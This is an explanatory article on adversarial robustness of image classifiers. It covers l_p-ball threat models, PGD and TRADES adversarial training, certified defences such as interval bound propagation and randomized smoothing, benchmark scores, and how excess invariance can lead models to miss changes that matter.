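# Robustness within l_p balls, excess invariance and the detection of adversarial examples

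## What does it mean for a model to be invariant within an l_p ball?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. It is invariant within an l_p ball when it gives the same answer to every input within a chosen distance of a known example. Researchers train classifiers to have this property, and can sometimes prove that they have it, because it protects against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, to cause a wrong answer. But if the ball around a picture of a handwritten 3 is too wide, it includes pictures that people read as a 5, and a classifier that is invariant within the ball labels all of them 3. Researchers first used this excess invariance to attack models. In separate work, for which the evidence is weaker, they have tried to use steady answers to detect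 attacks.

Most of this research concerns images. A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three per pixel if the image is in colour), and a neural network turns that list into one score per class, called a logit. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax formula converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people treat as probabilities. With logits of 2, 0 and 5 for "cat", "dog" and "truck", the prediction is "truck", with a softmax value of about 0.95. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal, so a tiny change to such an input can decide which class is predicted. A model is invariant within a ball if the decision boundary does not pass through it. The logits may still vary inside the ball, as long as the same one stays highest.

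The idea of deliberately pushing an input across the decision boundary is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, defeated simple spam filters by changing a few well-chosen words while leaving the message readable. For some years many people hoped that more complex, nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) showed how to attack those as well. The method computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the input moves the classifier's score fastest. It then follows the gradient step by step, staying within a set distance of the original input. A linear detector of malicious PDF files missed nearly all of them once the attacker had added five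 to ten keywords to each. On handwritten digits, the method made a classifier mistake a 3 for a 7, although the image hardly looked like a 7. Adding a term that drew the attack towards genuine 7s produced an image that looked like a mixture of the two digits, so the attack had begun to alter what the image showed.

In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made a similar discovery while studying what deep networks learn, and gave adversarial examples their name. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every image they tried, they found a change that people could barely see, although they had expected the depicted object to change. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks trained on different data. In one of their tests, random noise strong enough to make digits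 hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, whereas tailored changes less than a tenth as large left none. A classifier can therefore look very stable when tested with random noise and still misclassify an image close to almost every input.

### Measuring the distance between two images

To say that two images are close, one needs a measure of distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the family that the field uses, the l_p norms. If v is the list of differences between two images, pixel by pixel, then

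‖v‖_p = (|v_1|^p + |v_2|^p + … + |v_n|^p)^(1/p)

Three l_p norms matter in practice. Suppose a four-pixel image has brightnesses 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and we change them to 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. The differences are 0, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.

- The l_0 distance counts the pixels that differ, by however much. Here it is 2. (Strictly speaking l_0 is not a norm, since doubling a change does not double its size, but everyone calls it one.)
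- The l_2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance. Here it is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The l_∞ distance, the limit of the formula as p grows, is the largest change to any single pixel. Here it is 0.4.

The l_p ball of radius ε around an image contains every image whose l_p distance from it is at most ε. The altered image above lies outside the l_∞ ball of radius 0.3 but inside the one of radius 0.4. An l_∞ ball is a box in which every pixel can change by up to ε at the same time. An l_0 ball allows only a few pixels to change, but those can go from black to white. On an image of 28 by 28 pixels, shifting every pixel by 0.3 gives an l_∞ distance of 0.3, an l_2 distance of 8.4 and an l_0 distance of 784. A guarantee for one kind of ball therefore may not hold for another.

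Papers state ε on one of two scales. Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, but many researchers divide by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1. *Foolbox* (2017), a software library for measuring robustness, does this division automatically. On the 0-to-1 scale, a radius of 8/255, about 0.031, lets a pixel stored as 120 take any value from 112 to 128, and a radius of 0.3 lets it move by 76 steps in either direction. Converting from the 0-to-1 scale to the 0-to-255 scale multiplies l_2 and l_∞ distances by 255 but doesn't change l_0 distances.

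A reasonable radius depends on the images, and three collections recur in the literature. MNIST consists of 70,000 greyscale 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as trucks and birds. ImageNet is a much harder collection of larger photographs, which researchers usually sort into 1,000 classes. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used l_∞ balls of radius 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST radius can be larger because the digits are almost pure black and white, so a stroke usually remains legible after a loss of brightness that would ruin a photograph. But Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, leaving no classifier able to recover what it showed.

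These conventions are still in use. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) examines networks made robust at an l_∞ radius of 4/255, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) includes attacks at 16/255. Researchers don't regard l_p balls as a faithful model of real attackers. Someone disguising malware, for example, can change as much of the file as they like, provided the program still does its damage. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call l_p balls a highly limited setting but defend their use, arguing that they are precise and that a model which fails even there will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers. This argument supports l_p balls as a test that models should pass, but it doesn't establish that a model which passes is safe.

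### Two opposite errors

A model's answer is wrong if it differs from the right one, but no dataset supplies the right answer for an altered image. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) therefore assume an oracle O that gives the true label of any possible input, or the symbol ⊥ (a "garbage class") if the input has no sensible label. For digits, the oracle is human judgement. In their experiments, they showed images to a panel of people and counted a label as changed when at least 70% of the panel agreed on a new one.

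A small change that turns an input x into x′ can cause a classifier f to make an error in two ways. In both cases, f labels the original input correctly, meaning that f(x) = O(x), where O is an oracle.

| | Sensitivity-based adversarial example | Invariance-based adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | changes: f(x′) ≠ f(x) | stays: f(x′) = f(x) |
| True label | stays: O(x′) = O(x), by assumption | changes: O(x′) ≠ O(x), and O(x′) ≠ ⊥ |
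| Distance | ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε | ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε |

The adversarial examples of 2013 were sensitivity-based, or perturbation-based, as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) call them in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. In a sensitivity-based example, the model's output changes because of something that does not matter, whereas in an invariance-based example it stays the same even though something that matters has changed. Tramèr and colleagues show an MNIST image of a 3 that people see as a 5 after 20 of its 784 pixels change. An excessively invariant model still classifies it as a 3, which would have been correct if the 20 pixels had been meaningless specks. The condition O(x′) ≠ ⊥ excludes images that no longer show a recognizable digit. Without it, smearing the digit into an unreadable blot would count as a successful attack, because the model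 must always output one of the ten digits.

The table includes the words "by assumption" because the formal definition of a sensitivity-based example does not mention the oracle. It requires only that the model's answer changes and the distance is small, and it assumes that the true label stays the same. This assumption is convenient because a computer can check the distance and the model's answer millions of times, while checking the true label requires showing the image to people. Invariance-based examples are defined by a change in the true label, so the label has to be checked, which makes them much harder to produce automatically.

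The bound on distance is also necessary, because without it every ordinary test error would count as an invariance-based adversarial example. Suppose a model misclassifies an unmodified 8 as a 3. The model gives this 8 the same label as any 3 it classifies correctly, but their true labels differ, so the 8 would qualify even though nobody has attacked the model. With the bound, an example qualifies only if a small change to an input changes its true label and the model's prediction stays the same.

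*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) first defined invariance-based adversarial examples, without limiting their distance from the original input. The experiments did not need a limit because they required much more than an unchanged final answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues built images with entirely different content for which a network produced the same logits, all 1,000 of them for ImageNet, which would not happen in an ordinary test error. They also observed that without a limit, the same input can be either kind of adversarial example, depending on the starting point. An 8 that the model misreads as a 3 is a sensitivity-based example if we start from a similar 8 that the model reads correctly, and an invariance-based one if we start from a 3. We can tell which error the model has made only if we fix the starting point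 and limit the distance from it.

### What robust error measures

Most work on robustness has aimed at the first of these errors. The usual yardstick is the robust error of a classifier f at radius ε:

L_ε(f) = E[ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + Δ) ≠ y} ]

Here x is an example from the data, y is its label, and Δ is a change that the attacker may add. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside the braces is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the average over all examples. Because of the maximum, one harmful Δ anywhere in the ball makes the whole example count as an error. Robust accuracy is 1 minus the robust error. Nobody can try every Δ, since the l_∞ ball around an MNIST image has up to 2^784 corners alone, so researchers bound robust accuracy instead. An attack that finds harmful changes gives an upper bound, and a proof gives a lower bound. Adversarial training fits a model to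 the worst changes that an attack can find, with the aim of lowering robust error directly. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) still counts it among the most widely used defences.

Like the definition of a sensitivity-based example, the formula assumes that the label y of the original x stays correct for every Δ in the ball. If the 5 made from a 3 lies inside that ball, the formula counts "5" as an error and "3" as correct, so a model can reach a robust error of zero only by misclassifying that image. Szegedy and colleagues reasoned that imperceptibly tiny changes do not normally alter what an image shows, which is hard to dispute. But at a radius of 0.3 or 0.4 on MNIST, or 20 pixels in l_0, the changes are plainly visible. Whether they preserve the label depends on how people see the image, which cannot be determined from an l_p norm because it matches human perception only roughly.

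### What the attacker knows

Robust accuracy also depends on what the attacker knows. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge for attacks on detectors, which are defences that reject suspicious inputs instead of labelling them.

- An attacker who is unaware of the defence crafts adversarial examples against the bare classifier and does not know that a detector stands beside it.
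- A partly informed attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how its owners trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. Such an attacker can train a substitute and hope that whatever fools the copy also fools the original.
- A fully informed attacker knows everything, including the numerical parameters of the classifier and the detector, and can search for inputs that defeat both at once.

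Carlini and Wagner call the first of these "zero-knowledge". The term can be confusing because Biggio and Roli use it for an attacker who cannot see inside a model but can query it and observe its outputs.

Attackers often need only partial knowledge of a detector. In the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, attackers who trained their own copy of the detector on only 100 files did almost as well as attackers who had the real one. But the gap between an unaware attacker and an informed one can be enormous. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a nonlinear PDF malware detector against the most aggressive evasion they could think of, which succeeded for 0.025% of the malicious files. They attributed this low rate to the classifier's nonlinearity. Their attack was suited to linear classifiers, however, and when they later used the gradient method against nonlinear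 detectors, those proved vulnerable too.

For this reason Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the particular defence. They follow a principle that cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century, that one should assume the enemy knows how the system works. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. In their view, success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence is a bare minimum, and no evidence that the defence will survive one who knows about it.

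## How is a model made to keep its answer within the ball?

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the worst perturbation in a ball, so no search is needed. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds the results to get a score, and chooses between two classes by the score's sign. For example, with weights w = (1, −2, 0.5), the three-pixel image x = (0.6, 0.1, 0.4) has a score of 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the classifier picks the positive class.

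An attacker who may change every pixel by up to ε lowers the score most by darkening the first and third pixels, which have positive weights, and brightening the second, which has a negative one. Changing a pixel by ε lowers the score by ε times the size of its weight, so the total drop is ε × (1 + 2 + 0.5) = 3.5ε. The sum in brackets is the l_1 norm of the weights, written ‖w‖_1. The score reaches zero at ε = 0.6/3.5 ≈ 0.17, so the answer is constant throughout any l_∞ ball of smaller radius. An attack succeeds in a larger ball. At ε = 0.2, for example, the attacker can produce the image (0.4, 0.3, 0.2), which scores −0.1.

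The same classifier has different radii in other norms. An attacker with an l_2 budget lowers the score most by changing each pixel in proportion to its weight, and the distance to the decision boundary is the score divided by the l_2 norm of the weights, 0.6/√5.25 ≈ 0.26. The classifier has no protection against an attacker who may change a single pixel by any amount, since raising the second pixel from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the score to −0.2 and changes the answer.

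The l_1 norm also explains why tailored perturbations do more harm than random noise. Suppose an image has 784 pixels and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.1 in the worst direction shifts the score by 784 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.78. If the direction is random for each pixel, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.03.

A linear classifier gives the same answer throughout the l_∞ ball of radius ε around a training example if its weights w put the example's score more than ε‖w‖_1 on the correct side of zero. In a neural network, the effect of one pixel depends on all the others, so the most damaging direction changes from point to point inside the ball. Researchers therefore either search for a perturbation that is close to the worst and train on it, or calculate an upper bound on the effect of any perturbation in the ball.

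### Training on the worst perturbation an attack can find

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to make a loss L small on the training examples. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the softmax value that the network gives to the correct class: about 0.05 if that value is 0.95, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. Unlike a bare count of errors, it changes smoothly, so its gradient shows which way to adjust the parameters. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside this procedure:

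min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation δ that gives the current network the highest loss. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of finding parameters that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. If this maximum loss were close to zero for every example, no perturbation in the ball could change any answer.

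Projected gradient descent, or PGD, gives an approximate solution to the inner problem. For each training image it works as follows.

1. Start from a random point in the l_∞ ball around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, leaving the network's parameters alone.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
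4. Project the result back into the ball: any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value returns to the nearest permitted one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then use the final image, with its original label, in an ordinary training step.

In symbols, one step is x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x_t, y))), where Π is the projection. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 in a ball of radius 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. Suppose a pixel has the value 120, the random start puts it at 117, and the gradient stays positive. The first five steps take the pixel to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth would take it to 129, but the ball's upper limit for this pixel is 128, so the projection sets it to 128. On MNIST, they used 40 steps of size 0.01 in a ball of radius 0.3.

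PGD could easily fail to find the worst perturbation, because the loss inside the ball has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues took five test images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each one. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but of nearly the same height. They conjectured that any attack relying on gradients alone would do little better than PGD, so a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand the others too. For the outer problem, they relied on Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient computed at the worst perturbation is also a correct direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold for real networks, but the loss did fall steadily in training.

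The conjecture is reasonable evidence but not proof. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which PGD misses an adversarial image. After 200 steps from ten random starts on a handwritten 8, within an l_∞ radius of 0.1, the network still classified the image as an 8. An exhaustive search then found an image in the same ball that the network classifies as a 2. To reduce the risk of such misses, researchers now usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020), a set of four different attacks that needs no tuning for each model, though another attack might still succeed where those four fail.

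PGD is also slow, because every step of the attack requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for training with a ten-step attack at nine times that of ordinary training. A faster method, FGSM, takes a single step of size ε. On a linear classifier this finds the worst perturbation exactly, since the sign of the gradient is the sign of the weight. But Mądry and colleagues found that at large radii, neural networks trained with FGSM fitted the narrow set of images that the method produces and had no resistance to PGD. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares ten-step PGD with a one-step method that adds noise first, using a small network on CIFAR-100, a dataset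 similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. At a radius of 8/255, AutoAttack accuracy was 23.8% with PGD training and 22.7% with the one-step method. At 32/255, the figures were 4.1% and 0% respectively.

Adversarial training also needs larger networks. A simple boundary that separates the training images of two classes may still cut through the boxes around them, so a boundary that avoids every box has to bend more. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving the same class for every input, which is the easiest way to keep the answer constant in every ball but is useless for classification. Their larger networks did much better. On MNIST, the best one classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%, while the same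 architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3, the radius used in training.

### Separating accuracy from constancy

The loss in adversarial training mixes up two faults. A network may have a high loss at x + δ because it misclassifies x to begin with, or because it is right about x and changes its answer nearby. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error accordingly:

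robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unaltered examples that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right although the decision boundary passes within ε of them. Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

min over f of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term rewards correct answers on the unaltered images. The second penalizes the difference between the network's output at x and its output at x′, the nearby image where the two outputs differ most. This pushes the decision boundary away from the data. PGD searches for x′ starting from a slightly noisy copy of x, because at x itself the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

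The label y does not appear in the second term, so a network can learn constancy from unlabelled images. For the same reason, the term penalizes any change of output inside the ball, whether or not what the image shows has changed. If a 3 and a 5 lie within ε of each other, the term favours giving them the same answer.

The number 1/λ sets the exchange rate between the two goals. Zhang and colleagues trained one small network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031 with different values of it and tested each version with 20 steps of PGD:

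| Weight on constancy (1/λ) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Between the first row and the last, the network gained 24 points of robust accuracy and lost almost 10 points of ordinary, or clean, accuracy. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, the same change in 1/λ lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because MNIST is the easier task.

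### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

There are theoretical reasons to expect some loss of accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) constructs an artificial classification problem in which training for robustness can lower ordinary accuracy, and argues that the conflict is inherent rather than a result of poor training. Zhang and colleagues give a simpler example. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches between negative and positive every time the number increases by ε. A classifier that follows this rule makes no natural errors, but every number lies within ε of a switch, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but its answer never changes, so its robust error is only 50%, lower than that of the classifier that follows the rule.

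That example proves that the two measures can conflict, but they conflict there because the true label changes inside the ball, and the better classifier is penalised for changing its answer to match. Nobody thinks that perturbations within 8/255, the usual radius on CIFAR-10, change the true label of most images, so we can infer little from the example about how large the trade-off should be on that dataset.

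Several groups have replied that much of the loss in accuracy comes from a shortage of data and can be reduced. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with a method called robust self-training. An ordinary network is trained first and used to label many unlabelled images. A robust network is then trained to reproduce those labels on the images and on perturbed versions of them, so it learns from the more accurate network where labelled data are scarce. CIFAR-10 scores over time also support this reply. The 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues classifies 93.7% of unaltered images correctly, 6 percentage points more than the network of Mądry and colleagues, and is far more robust. Better training can therefore improve both accuracy and robustness, even though raising 1/λ trades accuracy for robustness when the network and dataset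 are fixed.

Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The most informative comparison is between a robust model and an ordinary model of the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.9 points lower at an l_∞ radius of 8/255, and 4.0 points lower at an l_2 radius of 0.5. The average loss was 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255 and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. Comparing each robust model with the best ordinary model gives larger gaps, up to 29.5 points on CIFAR-100, but much of that difference is due to newer and bigger architectures.

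Even the matched figures are rough. Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from published papers and public collections, where training recipes vary, and only 9 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models in the l_2 comparison had an exact match. About a quarter of the robust l_∞ models for CIFAR-10 had also trained on extra data, which may hide some of the accuracy lost to robust training. The averages also include weak models from 2018 and 2019. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks now come within two or three points of the accuracy of an ordinary network of similar design, but the most robust CIFAR-100 networks have not come that close.

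### Proving constancy with intervals

A network that has survived many attacks may still fail the next one. Certifying robustness requires a proof that no point in the ball gets a different answer. Exact methods determine whether such a point exists by turning the network into a system of equations and inequalities and searching it exhaustively. Gowal and colleagues used a commercial solver for this, with a limit of ten minutes per image, but it can handle only networks of moderate size. Conservative methods are faster, but they can only prove that the answer is constant or return an inconclusive result, sometimes even when the answer is constant.

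Interval bound propagation is the simplest conservative method. It replaces each pixel by the range of values that the pixel can take, and computes the range that each unit in the next layer can then reach. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, and the layer computes Wz + b, the outputs have

midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r

where |W| is the matrix W without its minus signs. For a single row of weights and a half-width of ε everywhere, the second expression is ε‖w‖_1, the same rule as for the linear classifier.

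Suppose a layer with two units receives the three-pixel image (0.6, 0.1, 0.4), with ε = 0.1. The first unit has the weights (1, −2, 0.5) from before, which give a midpoint of 0.6, a half-width of 0.35 and a range from 0.25 to 0.95. The second has weights (−1, 1, 1), which give a midpoint of −0.1, a half-width of 0.3 and a range from −0.4 to 0.2. Most networks next apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, applying it to the ends of a range gives the ends of the new range. The first range stays the same and the second becomes 0 to 0.2. If these two values are the logits of classes A and B, then A's logit is at least 0.25 and B's is at most 0.2, so the network answers A everywhere in the ball.

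At ε = 0.12 the proof fails, even though the answer is still A throughout the ball. The lowest value for A is now 0.18, below B's highest value of 0.26, but these two extremes cannot occur in the same image, because the first requires a darker third pixel and the second a brighter one. In the worst image for A, (0.48, 0.22, 0.52), A gets 0.30 and B gets 0.26. The intervals don't record which pixel values occur together, and in a deep network the resulting slack accumulates from layer to layer.

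Gowal and colleagues train the network so that the slack stays small. For each training image they compute the intervals, assign the correct class its lowest possible logit and every other class its highest, and calculate the loss on these worst-case values as well as the ordinary loss. They start with ε = 0 and raise it gradually, because training is unstable otherwise. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, which is less than PGD needs. In 2018 the method produced networks with a certified accuracy of about 92% on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 and 32% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, certified accuracy was 6% at a radius of 1/255. Later methods have improved on these figures.

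### Proving constancy with noise

Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network. It starts from any classifier f, preferably one trained on noisy images, and builds a new classifier g by majority vote. To classify x, one adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel many times over, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent class. The standard deviation σ sets the strength of the noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f returns the top class with probability at least p_A, and any other class with probability at most p_B, then g gives the same answer everywhere within the l_2 radius

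R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the area lies. It is 1.28 for p = 0.9 and −1.28 for p = 0.1. If σ = 0.5 and the top class gets 90% of the noisy votes, no other class can get more than 10%, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. If the top class gets 99% of the votes, the radius grows to 1.16.

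For two classes, the proof considers the worst-case classifier consistent with what is known about f. Moving from x to x + δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, so the worst-case classifier gives the top class 90% of the original cloud and as little as possible of the shifted one. Cohen and colleagues show that this classifier is linear, with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. To leave 90% of the cloud on the top class's side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from x, or 0.64 when σ = 0.5. The top class keeps its majority for any shift shorter than 0.64, because the centre of the cloud has not yet reached the boundary. No other classifier with the same votes at x can do worse. The bound cannot be improved without further knowledge of f, because f might be this linear classifier.

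Noise can provide a guarantee for g, even though resistance to random noise did not protect the networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested. The guarantee does not cover f, which may remain as fragile as before. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical l_2 length of about 194. A shift of 0.64 is small by comparison, so it can change only a limited share of the votes, even if it changes f's answer on the image without noise.

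Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so researchers estimate them by sampling. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. They calculated a cautious lower limit for p_A from the votes. If the limit was above one half, they certified the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), using this limit as p_A. Otherwise g abstained. Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit for p_A is about 0.99993, so with σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed about 1.9.

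More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the image. On full-sized ImageNet photographs, the 2019 classifiers had a certified accuracy of 49% at an l_2 radius of 0.5, and an accuracy of 67% on unaltered images. At a radius of 3, the best noise level was σ = 1, which gave a certified accuracy of 12% and an accuracy of 44% on unaltered images. Later work has raised these scores too. They are not comparable with l_∞ results at 4/255, because a 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the largest l_∞ ball that fits inside the l_2 ball of radius 0.5 has a radius of about a third of 1/255.

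### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate guarantees that a particular classifier gives the same answer to every input in a particular ball, but not that the answer is right. A classifier that labels every image "truck" would qualify for a certificate of unlimited radius on every image. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which counts a test image only if the constant answer matches its label. This excludes images the classifier got wrong to begin with, but certified accuracy, like robust error, still assumes that the label holds throughout the ball. If the true label changes within the certified radius, the classifier must be wrong on some inputs in the ball. Tramèr and colleagues found an MNIST model whose labels often differ from those people give to images inside its certified balls.

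The guarantee also covers only one norm and one radius. With randomized smoothing, it applies to the majority vote and has a small chance of error. Within those limits, it is much stronger than a good score against attacks, because no future attack can overturn it.

### Where the scores stand

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues started in 2020, ranks published defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its early lists show the need for a common test. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 94.8% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Four published defences had robust accuracies below 2%. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.0%, TRADES 53.1%, and the best entry of October 2020 65.9%. The organizers accept only certain kinds of defence because a fixed set of attacks can overestimate the robustness of the others.

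The scores have risen slowly since then. When Bunzel analysed the leaderboard in July 2026, its newest entries dated from 2024. The most robust model in each category was as follows, with the best ordinary model for comparison.

| Images | Ball | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l_∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | l_2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
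| CIFAR-100 | l_∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | l_∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

All four use a technique that Amini and colleagues introduced in *MeanSparse* (2024). It takes an adversarially trained network and replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which stops small variations from passing through the network. The ImageNet ball has only half the radius of the CIFAR-100 ball, which helps explain why the ImageNet score compares so well with the score for CIFAR-100, a much simpler dataset.

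These models differ in how much data they needed. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the strongest networks are also trained on artificial ones from image generators. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a large network on 500 million samples, with seven artificial images to each real one, and reached 73.7% under AutoAttack. Their method was otherwise familiar, with ten PGD steps per image and the TRADES loss. On ImageNet, 29 of the 30 models in Bunzel's study used no extra data. ImageNet training also tends to use attacks with fewer steps. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) uses four ImageNet models trained with only three PGD steps at 4/255, and 17 more from a RobustBench list of February 2025.

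Would more computing power close the gap? To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial data, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they estimated. They let B and E depend on how realistic the artificial images are. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains. The formula showed that earlier networks had been too large for the amount of data they were trained on. A network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record-holder, which had 267 million, using the same amount of training compute. The formula also predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Their best network took more than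 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. Reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors from 2024. That forecast extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude of compute from one family of networks, so we can have little confidence in the exact figure, and a better training method could change it.

The ceiling may exist because some attacked images no longer clearly show the object named in their label. AutoAttack fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the altered versions to three members of their own team and to GPT-4, and judged that 727 were no longer clear examples of their label. If people got every other image right, their average score on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, almost exactly where the formula levels off. The close match may be partly luck, since only three people took part,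 all from the research team, but the images themselves are hard to dismiss. Some had become too ambiguous for anyone to name. In 39% of the 727, the attack had produced a recognizable picture of something else, and most of the people gave the same "wrong" answer as the network. The benchmark still counts each of these as a failure of robustness.

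## Why does robustness in a ball make a model miss real changes?

A classifier that labels every image "3" is immune to sensitivity-based attacks, because its answer never changes. But an attacker can redraw a 3 as any other digit and the answer will still be "3". In 2019 Jacobsen and colleagues used this example to argue that the familiar trade-off between accuracy and robustness to irrelevant changes omits a third requirement, that the model respond to changes that matter.

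A far more accurate classifier can have the same defect. Suppose a program rounds every pixel of an MNIST image to the nearer of 0 (black) and 1 (white) before a neural network classifies it. Rounding barely lowers accuracy, because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. It also makes the classifier very robust in l_∞. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.4 can lower a white pixel from 1 to 0.6 or raise a black one from 0 to 0.4, but rounding reverses both changes. Only the few grey pixels at the edges of strokes can flip.

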